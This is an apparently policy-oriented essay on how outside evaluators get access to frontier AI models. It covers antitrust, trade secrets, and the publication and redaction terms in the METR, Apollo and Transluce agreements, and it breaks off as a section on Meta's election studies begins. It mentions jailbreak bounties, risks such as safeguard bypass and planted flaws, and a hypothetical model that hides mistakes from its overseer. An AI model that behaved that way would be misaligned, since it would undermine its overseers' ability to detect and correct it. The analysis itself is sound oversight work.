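In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against the exchange, which had made its members cut their private telephone lines to a Texas broker without telling him why or giving him a hearing. But in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), which involved a buying cooperative that had expelled an office-supply store, the Court held that expulsion isn't automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something rivals need in order to compete. So a vetting pool could probably expel a developer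 for not paying, as long as that developer could still run its own program. Refusing a rival would be much riskier if government agencies started buying only from developers whose auditors held the new body's certificate. A pool that turns away an evaluator should also give reasons and hear an appeal.

Developers have to be careful about agreeing on how much access to give. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. AI developers could probably set a common minimum for researcher access, but an understanding that nobody will offer more would look a lot like the carmakers' agreement. The broker should also keep each developer's release dates secret from the others, along with its revenue if fees depend on developer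 size.

Penalties are even harder to impose because, as King and Lenox note, antitrust rules often limit how far an industry association can punish members for breaking a collective agreement. FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator and the model for the planned AI body, can fine and expel its members because federal law gives it that role and a government agency supervises it. A body without government oversight would lack that legal protection.

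### Chemical makers and nuclear plants

The chemical industry tried to regulate itself without penalties. Its US trade association started Responsible Care in 1989. The program required all members, about 180 companies by the late 1990s, to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required each company to keep reducing its waste but didn't specify by how much, and King and Lenox point out that a program to save office paper could have satisfied this requirement. Each company graded its own progress once a year. No outsider had to check the grade, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

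King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the toxic emissions that plants must report to the government, adjusted for each plant's size and type of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox conclude that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. They also say that a program like this can act as a smoke screen, because a company that has an accident can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

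In later research, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that membership in Responsible Care cut accidents by more than two-thirds, although in a separate 2013 study they estimated that member plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants outside the program. This may be because an explosion does great damage to the company that has it, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. A voluntary pool of AI developers might likewise do well at preventing dramatic incidents but badly at preventing harms that build up slowly.

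An association official told the Duke Chronicle for *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the association had replaced its codes and added a security program with outside verification. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* credits King's research with a direct role in reforming the program, though King taught at the school. King lists an outside threat and impartial checks among the features that effective programs share.

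American nuclear companies had both. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on more than 100 interviews to describe how INPO helped turn around the industry's appalling safety practices. The title refers to the companies' belief that one more accident anywhere could put them all out of business.

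INPO sends teams of experienced operators into each plant and gives the plant a grade. It doesn't publish the grades, but the chief executives hear one another's at a private conference. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says INPO works partly because of this pressure, along with follow-up and insurance rates. Devanney, a critic of the government regulator, writes on his blog that a plant could hardly get insurance without belonging to INPO. He also stresses a federal law that makes reactor owners contribute to the cost of one another's accidents. The law probably mattered less when INPO began than he suggests, because in 1979 it capped the contribution at $5 million per reactor, far less than a company would lose if its plant closed.

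The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a nuclear plant. King and Lenox report that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) twice gave the NRC its private assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO had pressed for better management for years with little success. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO then sent a scathing letter to the owner's board, and top executives soon left.

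Not everyone thinks the NRC was much of a threat. In *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, POGO, a group that investigates government failures, accuses it of leaving the industry to regulate itself. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid. The consulting firm StoneTurn notes that the NRC had placed the plant in its top category just before. INPO hadn't prevented the problem either. Still, no US commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

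AI developers could copy INPO's inspections more easily than they could recreate the conditions that made companies accept them. In the 1980s most electricity companies were regional monopolies, so a utility in Ohio lost nothing when one in Georgia learned from it, and it could usually pass INPO's fees on to its customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. Drug companies also compete, yet they use common platforms to handle requests for trial data, so rivalry doesn't rule out sharing, but it does give companies more to lose from each disclosure. AI developers also have no insurer that requires membership and, unless a law creates one, no regulator like the NRC. INPO also keeps its grades secret, and an AI version that did the same might make models safer without making anyone outside the industry more confident in them.

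### Bug bounties as shared vetting

Companies that compete with one another already pay the same intermediaries to vet hackers. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd run bug bounty programs for many companies, which reward hackers for reporting security flaws. A hacker signs up once and builds a record across those companies' programs. The platform checks incoming reports, handles payment and, for sensitive work, can limit a program to people whose identity and background it has checked.

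The US Defense Department used HackerOne for its first bounty program, in 2016. More than 1,400 people registered, and anyone due a reward had to pass a background check. Participants found 138 genuine flaws in the department's public websites. The program cost about $150,000, roughly half of it in rewards, and the defense secretary estimated that an ordinary outside audit would have cost more than $1 million.

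Free-riding is a minor problem in bug bounties because a flaw in one company's website usually doesn't exist in another's, so the company that pays gets nearly all of the benefit. Each company also chooses what hackers may test and has a say in when they can publish. Frontier developers have accepted these terms. OpenAI has used Bugcrowd since 2023, and Anthropic worked with HackerOne on a bounty for jailbreaks in 2024.

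A platform like this could take on more of a broker's work, starting with identity checks and standard contracts. It would have to change how it pays people, because a bounty rewards only a confirmed flaw, and a researcher who spends six months showing that a model's good behavior persists after fine-tuning has no flaw to report. It would also have to handle a large number of submissions. In January 2026 the developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, ended their bounty program after receiving many worthless AI-generated reports. A broker could expect plenty of worthless applications too if one form gave access to six developers' models.

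Putting the vetting in one place also gives thieves a single target. In 2022 HackerOne discovered that an employee had been copying hackers' reports and reselling the flaws to its customers, and fired him within days. An employee of an AI access broker could do more harm, because they might know which researchers had access to a model without safeguards and what those researchers had found.

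## Trade secrets and control over what is published

A dishonest employee at an intermediary could pass a developer's secrets to a rival, or help someone steal or attack the developer's model. Developers that give researchers access also risk having them publish findings that are true but damaging.

These fears call for different remedies. Suppose an evaluator studies how a developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests. A rival that learns the method saves months of experiments, and developers usually guard against this with a confidentiality agreement. A criminal who steals the evaluator's password may get a version of the model without safeguards, so the developer needs computer security. If the evaluator reports that the training doesn't work, customers may leave. The developer should then fix the training, but it may be tempted to use the confidentiality agreement to suppress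 the report instead.

Anthropic says it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A company is unlikely to announce that it withheld a finding because it was embarrassing, so any evidence of that motive has to come from contracts and how companies use them.

### What trade-secret law protects

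Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A cheaper way to train a model easily meets the first condition.

A developer doesn't lose a trade secret by showing it to an evaluator who has promised confidentiality. The Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that owners lose their right when they disclose a secret to people who have no duty to protect it. An evaluator who signs an agreement has that duty, and the developer can sue if the evaluator breaks it. But the law is better at deterring leaks than repairing the damage, because a court can't make a published secret confidential again and a nonprofit evaluator couldn't pay for a developer's lost lead in AI.

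Courts don't expect perfect security. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a maker of printing presses had let suppliers keep copies of its drawings under confidentiality agreements, and a competitor somehow obtained some. A lower court threw out the case because it thought Rockwell had been too lax. An appeals court revived it, reasoning that tighter precautions have costs and that a jury should normally weigh those costs against the benefits.

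Failing to follow the procedures in a confidentiality agreement can do more harm to a trade-secret claim than imperfect security. In *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013), the agreement protected information shared in conversation only if the owner confirmed in writing within 20 days that it was confidential. Convolve didn't always do so, and an appeals court held that it had lost its trade-secret claims over the information it hadn't confirmed. Evaluators who work inside a company hear a lot in conversation, so their contracts should protect spoken information automatically.

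For researcher access, reasonable measures would probably include a signed agreement before work starts, a description of what is secret, a log of the files each person opens, and the return or deletion of those files at the end. A developer can take all of these measures without refusing access. They are easier to arrange with one intermediary than with forty universities, many of which restrict research that a sponsor can block from publication.

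Much of the information that embarrasses a company is not a trade secret. A finding that a model deceives its users harms the developer because customers hear about it, but rivals can't use it to build anything. In *Public Citizen v. FDA* (1983), a case about public access to safety data on lens implants, a federal appeals court said that competitive harm meant harm from rivals using the information, not from unhappy customers or embarrassing publicity. The Supreme Court dropped the competitive-harm test for public-records requests in 2019, but the distinction is still useful in contracts. Failed methods are a harder case, because a rival can save money by knowing what didn't work, and courts sometimes protect that knowledge.

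Parties can also agree to keep information confidential when it isn't a trade secret, so what a researcher can publish depends more on the contract than on the statute.

### One intermediary against many researchers

A developer can estimate its yearly expected loss from leaks by multiplying, for each person with access, the chance of a leak by the damage it would do, and then adding up the results. The figures here are invented:

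| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 academics fine-tune last year's model and deal directly with the developer | 40 × 0.5% × $20m | $4.0m |
| The same 40 go through a broker, which vets them better but holds some sensitive files | 40 × 0.3% × $20m + 1% × $50m | $2.9m |
| Six evaluators see how the developer trains its newest model | 6 × 0.5% × $200m | $6.0m |
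| The same six work only on the developer's premises and machines | 6 × 0.2% × $200m | $2.4m |

The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 18% with the 40 academics and 3% with the six evaluators working off-site. But the expected damage is greater with the evaluators, because a leak from one of them would do ten times as much harm. Giving access to fewer people therefore reduces a developer's risk only if the developer doesn't also show them much more.

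An access broker vets academics better, but they can still leak secrets, and secrets can also leak through the broker's own staff and files. In this example, the broker's advantage disappears if a leak from the broker would cost more than $160 million, so the developer should keep the research on its own servers and give the broker little worth stealing.

Damage of $200 million is plausible. In 2017 Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, accused a former engineer of taking about 14,000 files before he founded a startup that Uber bought. Uber settled the case for shares worth about $245 million. The engineer had been an employee, not an outside researcher, and AI developers face the same danger from their own staff. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a rival. Six outside researchers add little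 to the risk from hundreds of employees who know the same things.

### When one evaluator knows several rivals' secrets

An evaluator, however, can hold secrets from several competitors at once, which an employee normally can't. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR access in the same few weeks. A thief who broke into METR then could have looked for all four companies' secrets in one place. If that makes thieves try harder and doubles the chance of a leak, each company's expected loss doubles, even though none has shared anything more.

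Trade secrets can also leak unintentionally. An evaluator who has seen how one company solved a problem might ask another company a question that reveals the solution.

METR (2026) describes how it tries to prevent this. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff refer to the developer as the playful-panda lab, even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it writes. New employees practise answering awkward questions in live mock interviews. METR also lists some easy mistakes. One is telling someone that METR doesn't have access to a model, because enough such denials reveal which models it does have access to. Another is betting on public prediction markets about things its staff may know from their work.

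These rules also limit criticism. METR asks staff not to make sweeping comparisons outside official communications, such as saying that no lab is close to some capability. This is sensible, because such a remark could reveal what staff have seen in private, but it makes the people who know most about how developers compare unusually careful about what they say on the subject.

For the four-company study, METR wrote each company a private report based on its evaluations and analysis. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. METR says the companies cut nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. One intermediary can therefore work with rival companies and still publish its findings, at least when the access is moderate.

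Some information should reach an AI company's competitors. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, points out that sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult, so AI companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from what they publish. If one company finds a better way to catch a misbehaving agent, the public benefits when the others copy it, whereas the spread of a cheaper training method mostly harms the company that invented it. A contract that treats both as equally secret is therefore more restrictive than it needs to be.

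There is little evidence about how often evaluators leak. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole its API key in March and used a substantial amount of credits on public models. In May, someone tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. The incidents show that people do attack evaluators, but they don't give a rate that a developer could put into the table.

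### Matching security to the kind of access

Different kinds of access create different security risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort them in an Access–Risk Matrix for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. The matrix sets six types of access, from querying a model to reaching the computers it runs on, against seven risks, and gives an indicative severity for each combination. The risks are:

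- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

METR's stolen API key belongs under credentials and its exposed connection under accidental exposure. The framework also separates reading a model's internals from changing them, because someone who can read the weights might copy them and someone who can change them might plant a flaw. A developer that lets a postdoc fine-tune a separate copy can avoid the danger of a planted flaw by never releasing that copy.

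Hurel and colleagues then match the risks with technical, procedural and contractual safeguards, and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible for each. This is more useful than a single "sensitive" label because a developer can identify which risk a proposed study creates and use only the safeguards that study needs.

The matrix grew out of three workshops and other consultations involving 39 experts, so its severity ratings reflect informed opinion rather than incident counts. Google supported the project, though the paper says its views aren't necessarily Google's. The seven risks don't include embarrassment to the developer from an accurate report. A company can therefore use the framework to justify requiring researchers to work in a secure room or limiting access to a short list of people, but not to justify removing an unfavorable result.

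There is a good case for having evaluators work in locked rooms on the developer's premises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI governance, argues that embedded assessments can give evaluators deeper access under stronger security controls. If a developer sends files to an evaluator's office, it creates a second copy that it can't guard. If the evaluator reads them on the developer's machines, the developer can block copying, log what each person opens and end the access within minutes, so evaluators leave with only what they remember.

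However, on-site work reduces evaluators' independence. Transluce will work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. Whoever runs a computer can usually see what happens on it, so a developer could learn which questions worry the evaluators, and perhaps read a draft, weeks earlier than intended. A contract could let the developer inspect those machines only when it has a specific security concern, and require it to tell the evaluator afterward.

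### The publication terms, clause by clause

Recent contracts give developers less control over publication than some earlier ones did. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed only some wording and details of method in response to its comments. The newer arrangements are narrower in some ways:

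| Arrangement | What the developer can remove | What the evaluator can say about removals | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it | Anthropic can't veto the report |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Limits on publishing what employees say |
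| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | No published results on internal-only models |

Developers need to see a draft before publication because an evaluator may not recognise a secret. A detail that looks trivial to an outsider might show a rival which of two training methods works. Anthropic's review in the autumn seems to have been quick. METR's staff worked at Anthropic until October 29 and published on November 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

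OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay protects users while the company fixes a flaw that criminals could exploit, but a delay until after a product launch mostly protects sales. Transluce's summary of its terms includes no maximum length for OpenAI's advance review. A fixed period, extended only while the developer is fixing a dangerous flaw, would still protect users and make it harder to delay publication to protect sales.

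A right to redact "any non-public information" covers every secret, but it also covers every new finding, because a finding isn't public until someone publishes it. Anthropic could have used this wording to remove METR's conclusions but didn't. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's better version, under which OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. The word "simply" still leaves a gap, since a company that dislikes a finding can usually give another reason to redact it.

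Apollo also can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Part of the reason is accuracy. An engineer may be guessing or describing last month's system, and OpenAI shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark. But if an engineer said that nobody was reading the monitoring alerts in August, OpenAI could decline to attest to that, and Apollo would need to find logs that prove it. The clause gives OpenAI a partial veto over the kind of evidence that embedded staff are best placed to collect. Apollo can at least say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

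The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the hardest of these terms to defend. A company has an interest in hiding what it plans to sell next, and a detailed score could give that away. But OpenAI didn't intend to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Under Transluce's terms, a similar discovery about an internal model would reach OpenAI's leaders but not the public. Transluce could instead publish the behavior, using a codename for the model and leaving out its capability scores, which would hide most of what a rival wants to know.

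Transluce has two partial remedies. Disagreements can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and oversees safety, and Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. Managers therefore can't keep a result from the committee, but customers and regulators benefit only if the committee acts.

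The right to say what is missing from a publication does the developer the least harm. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of its pilot. A sentence such as "OpenAI removed evidence that this conclusion depends on" normally doesn't help a rival build anything, and it gives readers a reason to trust the conclusion less. Developers that object even to this are probably protecting their reputation.

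### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

The November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research tested these terms on information that rivals would badly want. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny reported that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

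METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. It also guessed that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The published evidence includes scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that these scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

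A reader who saw only the benchmark scores could therefore put the acceleration almost anywhere between hardly any and nearly a tripling. METR had more evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

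The redactions kept readers from checking METR's judgment where it mattered most. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Other experts could have helped interpret it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists the absence of any observed bottleneck among the report's central conclusions and regrets that Anthropic's redactions affected this point. The report led many people to expect AI to start improving itself rapidly sooner than they had thought, he adds, so their new forecasts relied partly on evidence they couldn't see.

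Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask for the redacted material. In a reply dated December 4, White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee either the full report or the missing information (White, 2026). White wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. White also accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

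Trade-secret law partly supports that refusal. METR is contractually bound to keep Anthropic's secrets, but parliamentary privilege protects committees that publish evidence, so Anthropic would have had little recourse if MPs had released the report. The company could still have offered a confidential briefing on the less sensitive parts, or let a technical adviser under a confidentiality agreement read the report for the committee.

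Anthropic's stated reason is believable. A rival that knew which uses of AI speed up research could copy them. The company also let METR publish a conclusion that was likely to alarm regulators, and it had accepted plain criticism before. In May, METR (2026) reported that one section of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

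One omission is harder to explain as secrecy. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said it was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess but left out this uncertainty. Including it would have shown the public that the company was less sure than it sounded, while giving rivals almost nothing useful beyond the published claim that the speedup was below 2.

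METR found and published that difference, which is a good argument for letting evaluators see the private version of a report. The looser contract also led to more redactions than the stricter one. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from a single internal report, under a veto, and had nothing redacted, while the November team saw far more and had to leave much of it out. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness, because a company that shows evaluators little has little to remove.

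### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who work inside a company also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact for it.

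OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. On October 9, it repeated publicly that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

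Korbak gives a different account. He says OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it.

In a joint letter on October 8, the three denied wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information. They feared that the company might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

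Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information was involved. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to enforce its rules, because a company that tolerates careless sharing weakens its claim to have taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets. But if Korbak gave information only to METR, and METR had a duty to keep it confidential, the disclosure wouldn't have destroyed a trade secret. It could still have broken company policy, for example by going beyond the agreed scope of the investigation.

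Forlini quotes the letter's claim that the dismissals are making employees afraid to speak up. Whether or not OpenAI was right, an engineer who sees METR's contact lose his job, and doesn't know exactly why, will probably tell the next evaluator less. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects employees who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but it has no provision for telling a private evaluator.

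OpenAI kept working with METR and signed a new agreement with it about six weeks later, along with agreements that gave the other assessors access to only some of its staff. The list of approved contacts and Apollo's attestation clause may be a response to the dispute, or the company's lawyers might have wanted them anyway. They have one advantage for employees, who can now find out in advance whether they are allowed to talk. A contract should also state which subjects listed employees can discuss and promise that the company won't punish an honest answer within those limits.

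### How a contract can separate secrets from reputation

Evaluators and developers can use the distinction in *Public Citizen* to decide what the developer can remove before publication. The developer can remove a sentence if the damage would come from a rival building something with it or an attacker using it, but not if the damage would come only from customers, investors or regulators reacting to it.

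Suppose a draft reports that a model hid its mistakes from its overseer in 12% of the checkpoints from a training run, and names the training method and the number of chips. The developer can fairly remove the method and the number of chips, but the finding about hidden mistakes should stay because it would barely help a rival build a better model. Most disputes should be about separating such details from a finding, and an evaluator can often agree to vaguer wording instead of a cut.

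Before the study starts, the two sides could also list the types of information the developer may remove, such as the size of training runs, sources of data, unreleased products and working jailbreaks. Because neither side knows the results yet, the developer has less chance to shape the list to hide a bad one. Afterward, the developer would have to name the item on the list that justifies each redaction. Evaluators could also check whether the developer has already published the kind of information it wants to remove. A company that publishes its models' good scores on a test can't easily claim that a bad score of the same kind is a trade secret.

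Someone other than the developer should decide disputed cases. For example, Anthropic's February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR said in its earlier review of the report that it hadn't assessed whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. An access broker's panel could decide these cases, as could a retired engineer acting as a neutral expert under a confidentiality agreement. The engineer would have no product to protect, but would have to learn the secret to rule on it.

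Redactions should also expire. Details of a training method that would help a rival today may be common knowledge in two years, and the evaluator could then publish the full evidence for others to check. A company that redacts only to protect a competitive advantage loses little by agreeing to an expiry date.

None of these rules will work for a few redactions, because even describing them would reveal the secret, as METR found at Anthropic. In those cases the developer could let a second evaluator read the hidden evidence and say whether it reaches the same conclusion as the first. Readers could then rely on two independent judgments instead of one, though a few more people would know the secret.

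## What a developer gains from running its own program

A developer that runs its own access program writes the terms. Researchers who apply have little to bargain with, so they can only accept those terms or go without access. METR and Apollo, by contrast, negotiate with developers over redactions, checkpoints and access to staff.

### What the programs offer

Most academics who receive any support get credits for the ordinary interface. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year, for its publicly available models. According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, OpenAI's staff check that applicants and their institutions are genuine and judge whether each proposal fits the program's research priorities. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, describes a similar program at Anthropic,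 which also gave $1,000, without fine-tuning or an exemption from the usage policy.

The Anthropic Fellows Program gives much more support to fewer people. Anthropic has taken on more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Each gets funding, a mentor at the company and about $15,000 of computing a month for four months. The computing alone is worth about 60 times a standard credit grant.

Developers also vet people who want to use a model, rather than study it, for sensitive work in which it could do real damage. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes some safeguards for security professionals. OpenAI has a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, whose current application form is *Request Daybreak Access*. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the life sciences.

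| Program | Who can join | What they get | How access can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researcher credits | People at universities, research organisations and nonprofits | Up to $1,000 in credits | Suspension for breaking the usage policies, with an appeal |
| Anthropic Fellows | Engineers and researchers; no PhD or publications needed | Funding, a mentor and about $60,000 of computing | After four months |
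| Anthropic cyber, Defense tier | Organisations and individuals, including independent researchers | Fewer blocks on defensive work, such as analysing malware | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it if it sees violations |
| Anthropic cyber, Red Team tier | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and tools for them | Same |
| Anthropic cyber, Specialized tier | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Same |
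| OpenAI biology | Vetted organisations | Models for approved biology research | OpenAI can suspend it at its sole discretion, without a refund |

Publication terms vary. Fellows are supposed to produce something public, and over 65% have published. OpenAI recruited the paid experts in its Red Teaming Network through an open call in 2023, and they sometimes see models before release. Harrington and Vermeulen report that developers strongly expect such testers to maintain confidentiality because they worry about leaks.

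### Choosing topics and people

A company that chooses which proposals to support can direct outside researchers to its own problems. When Anthropic launched the fellowship in 2024, it wrote that supporting new researchers could speed up progress on its safety priorities. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of attacks. The method became a key part of the safeguards on Anthropic's more dangerous models, benefiting the public as well as the company.

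The public loses when a company leaves out topics it would rather nobody studied, because this can distort the overall picture even if every study is honest. Suppose 100 researchers apply, half of their projects would uncover a serious problem, and the company can support 20. If it chose at random, about ten of the 20 would find a problem. If the projects that would uncover a problem looked threatening and the company were half as likely to pick them, only about seven would.

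Harrington and Vermeulen give better evidence that developers can act as gatekeepers than of how often they do. They combined desk research with interviews of outside researchers, but their passage on gatekeeping relies mostly on program terms and earlier papers, including the one by Longpre and colleagues. Some of their examples are still informative. Anthropic's contribution to the US government's shared AI research resource was for climate projects by ten researchers and did not cover evaluations of Claude. OpenAI acknowledged that its outside testers for GPT-4 were skewed toward English-speaking academics in the United States, Canada and Britain.

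Companies also give more to people who use their models than to people who study them. In August 2026 Anthropic was offering scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project. The difference between that and a $1,000 grant may partly reflect need, since designing proteins takes a lot of computing, but scientists who build their work around Claude may also become paying customers.

Recruiting is the benefit an intermediary would find hardest to replace. More than 35% of past fellows went on to work at Anthropic full-time. An employer learns far more about someone from four months of shared work than from an interview. This hiring mostly benefits the company. The public gets more people working on safety, but some of them could otherwise have evaluated Anthropic from outside. Anthropic says it has also supported many fellows who went to other organisations.

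Applications also give the company ideas. Researchers have to describe their plans when they apply, so the company learns what outsiders intend to study long before they publish, even if it rejects them and gives them nothing in return. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), for safety researchers who wanted to try o3-mini before its release, let the company use any feedback "without restriction". If a researcher proposes a better safety test, everyone gains when the company adopts it, though the researcher may not get credit.

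### Hearing about flaws first

When a fellow finds a new jailbreak, the mentor is likely to hear about it the same day, so the company can block it before the paper appears. If a stranger posts a jailbreak online, the company and criminals learn about it at the same time. OpenAI's early-access terms also let it read researchers' prompts and the model's answers to enforce its rules, so it didn't have to wait for a report.

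This head start also protects users if criminals could exploit the flaw, but otherwise it serves only the company. Suppose a fellow shows that a model flatters users who describe delusions. The company might suggest more experiments, which could delay the paper until the model it describes is out of date. A fellow who hopes for a job at the company may have a reason to delay the paper without being asked.

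A developer can keep the useful part of this advantage without choosing the researchers. A broker's contract could require anyone who finds a dangerous flaw to tell the developer at once and wait a fixed time before publishing, much as bug bounties already do.

### Speed and the power to stop

A developer that runs its own program can approve applicants quickly when it chooses to. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team responses. It sets no target for the Specialized tier, where it reviews every organisation together with the US government. OpenAI automated its identity checks when it launched its cyber program in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

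Academics who apply for credits wait longer. OpenAI reviews their applications four times a year and then takes four to six weeks to deliver the credits, so someone who just misses the March review won't receive them until July. That is still much faster than the Frontier Model Forum's safety fund, which took about a year to choose its second group of projects. But the delay comes from how OpenAI runs the program, and a broker that reviewed applications monthly could be faster.

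The power to end access matters more. Cutting off a tester who attacks a real hospital benefits the public as much as the company, but OpenAI can also suspend a participant in its cyber program to protect the integrity of its services "or its business". A company could interpret those words to cover a researcher who is merely inconvenient. There is no sign that OpenAI has done so, but a doctoral student who needs three years of access has to consider the possibility.

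Direct contracts also shift some legal risk onto participants. Under both its cyber and biology terms, OpenAI can make a participating organisation pay for third parties' claims if someone using the organisation's access breaks the terms. The cyber program also removes the usual limits on a customer's liability. A bank can afford to cover such claims, but a small research nonprofit probably can't, so the developer has the least protection with the participants it knows least about.

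### The 2020 election studies at Meta

Facebook, now Meta, ran perhaps the best-documented test of research under a company's control. In 2020 it agreed to study its effect on that year's US election with 17 outside academics, led by Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University.

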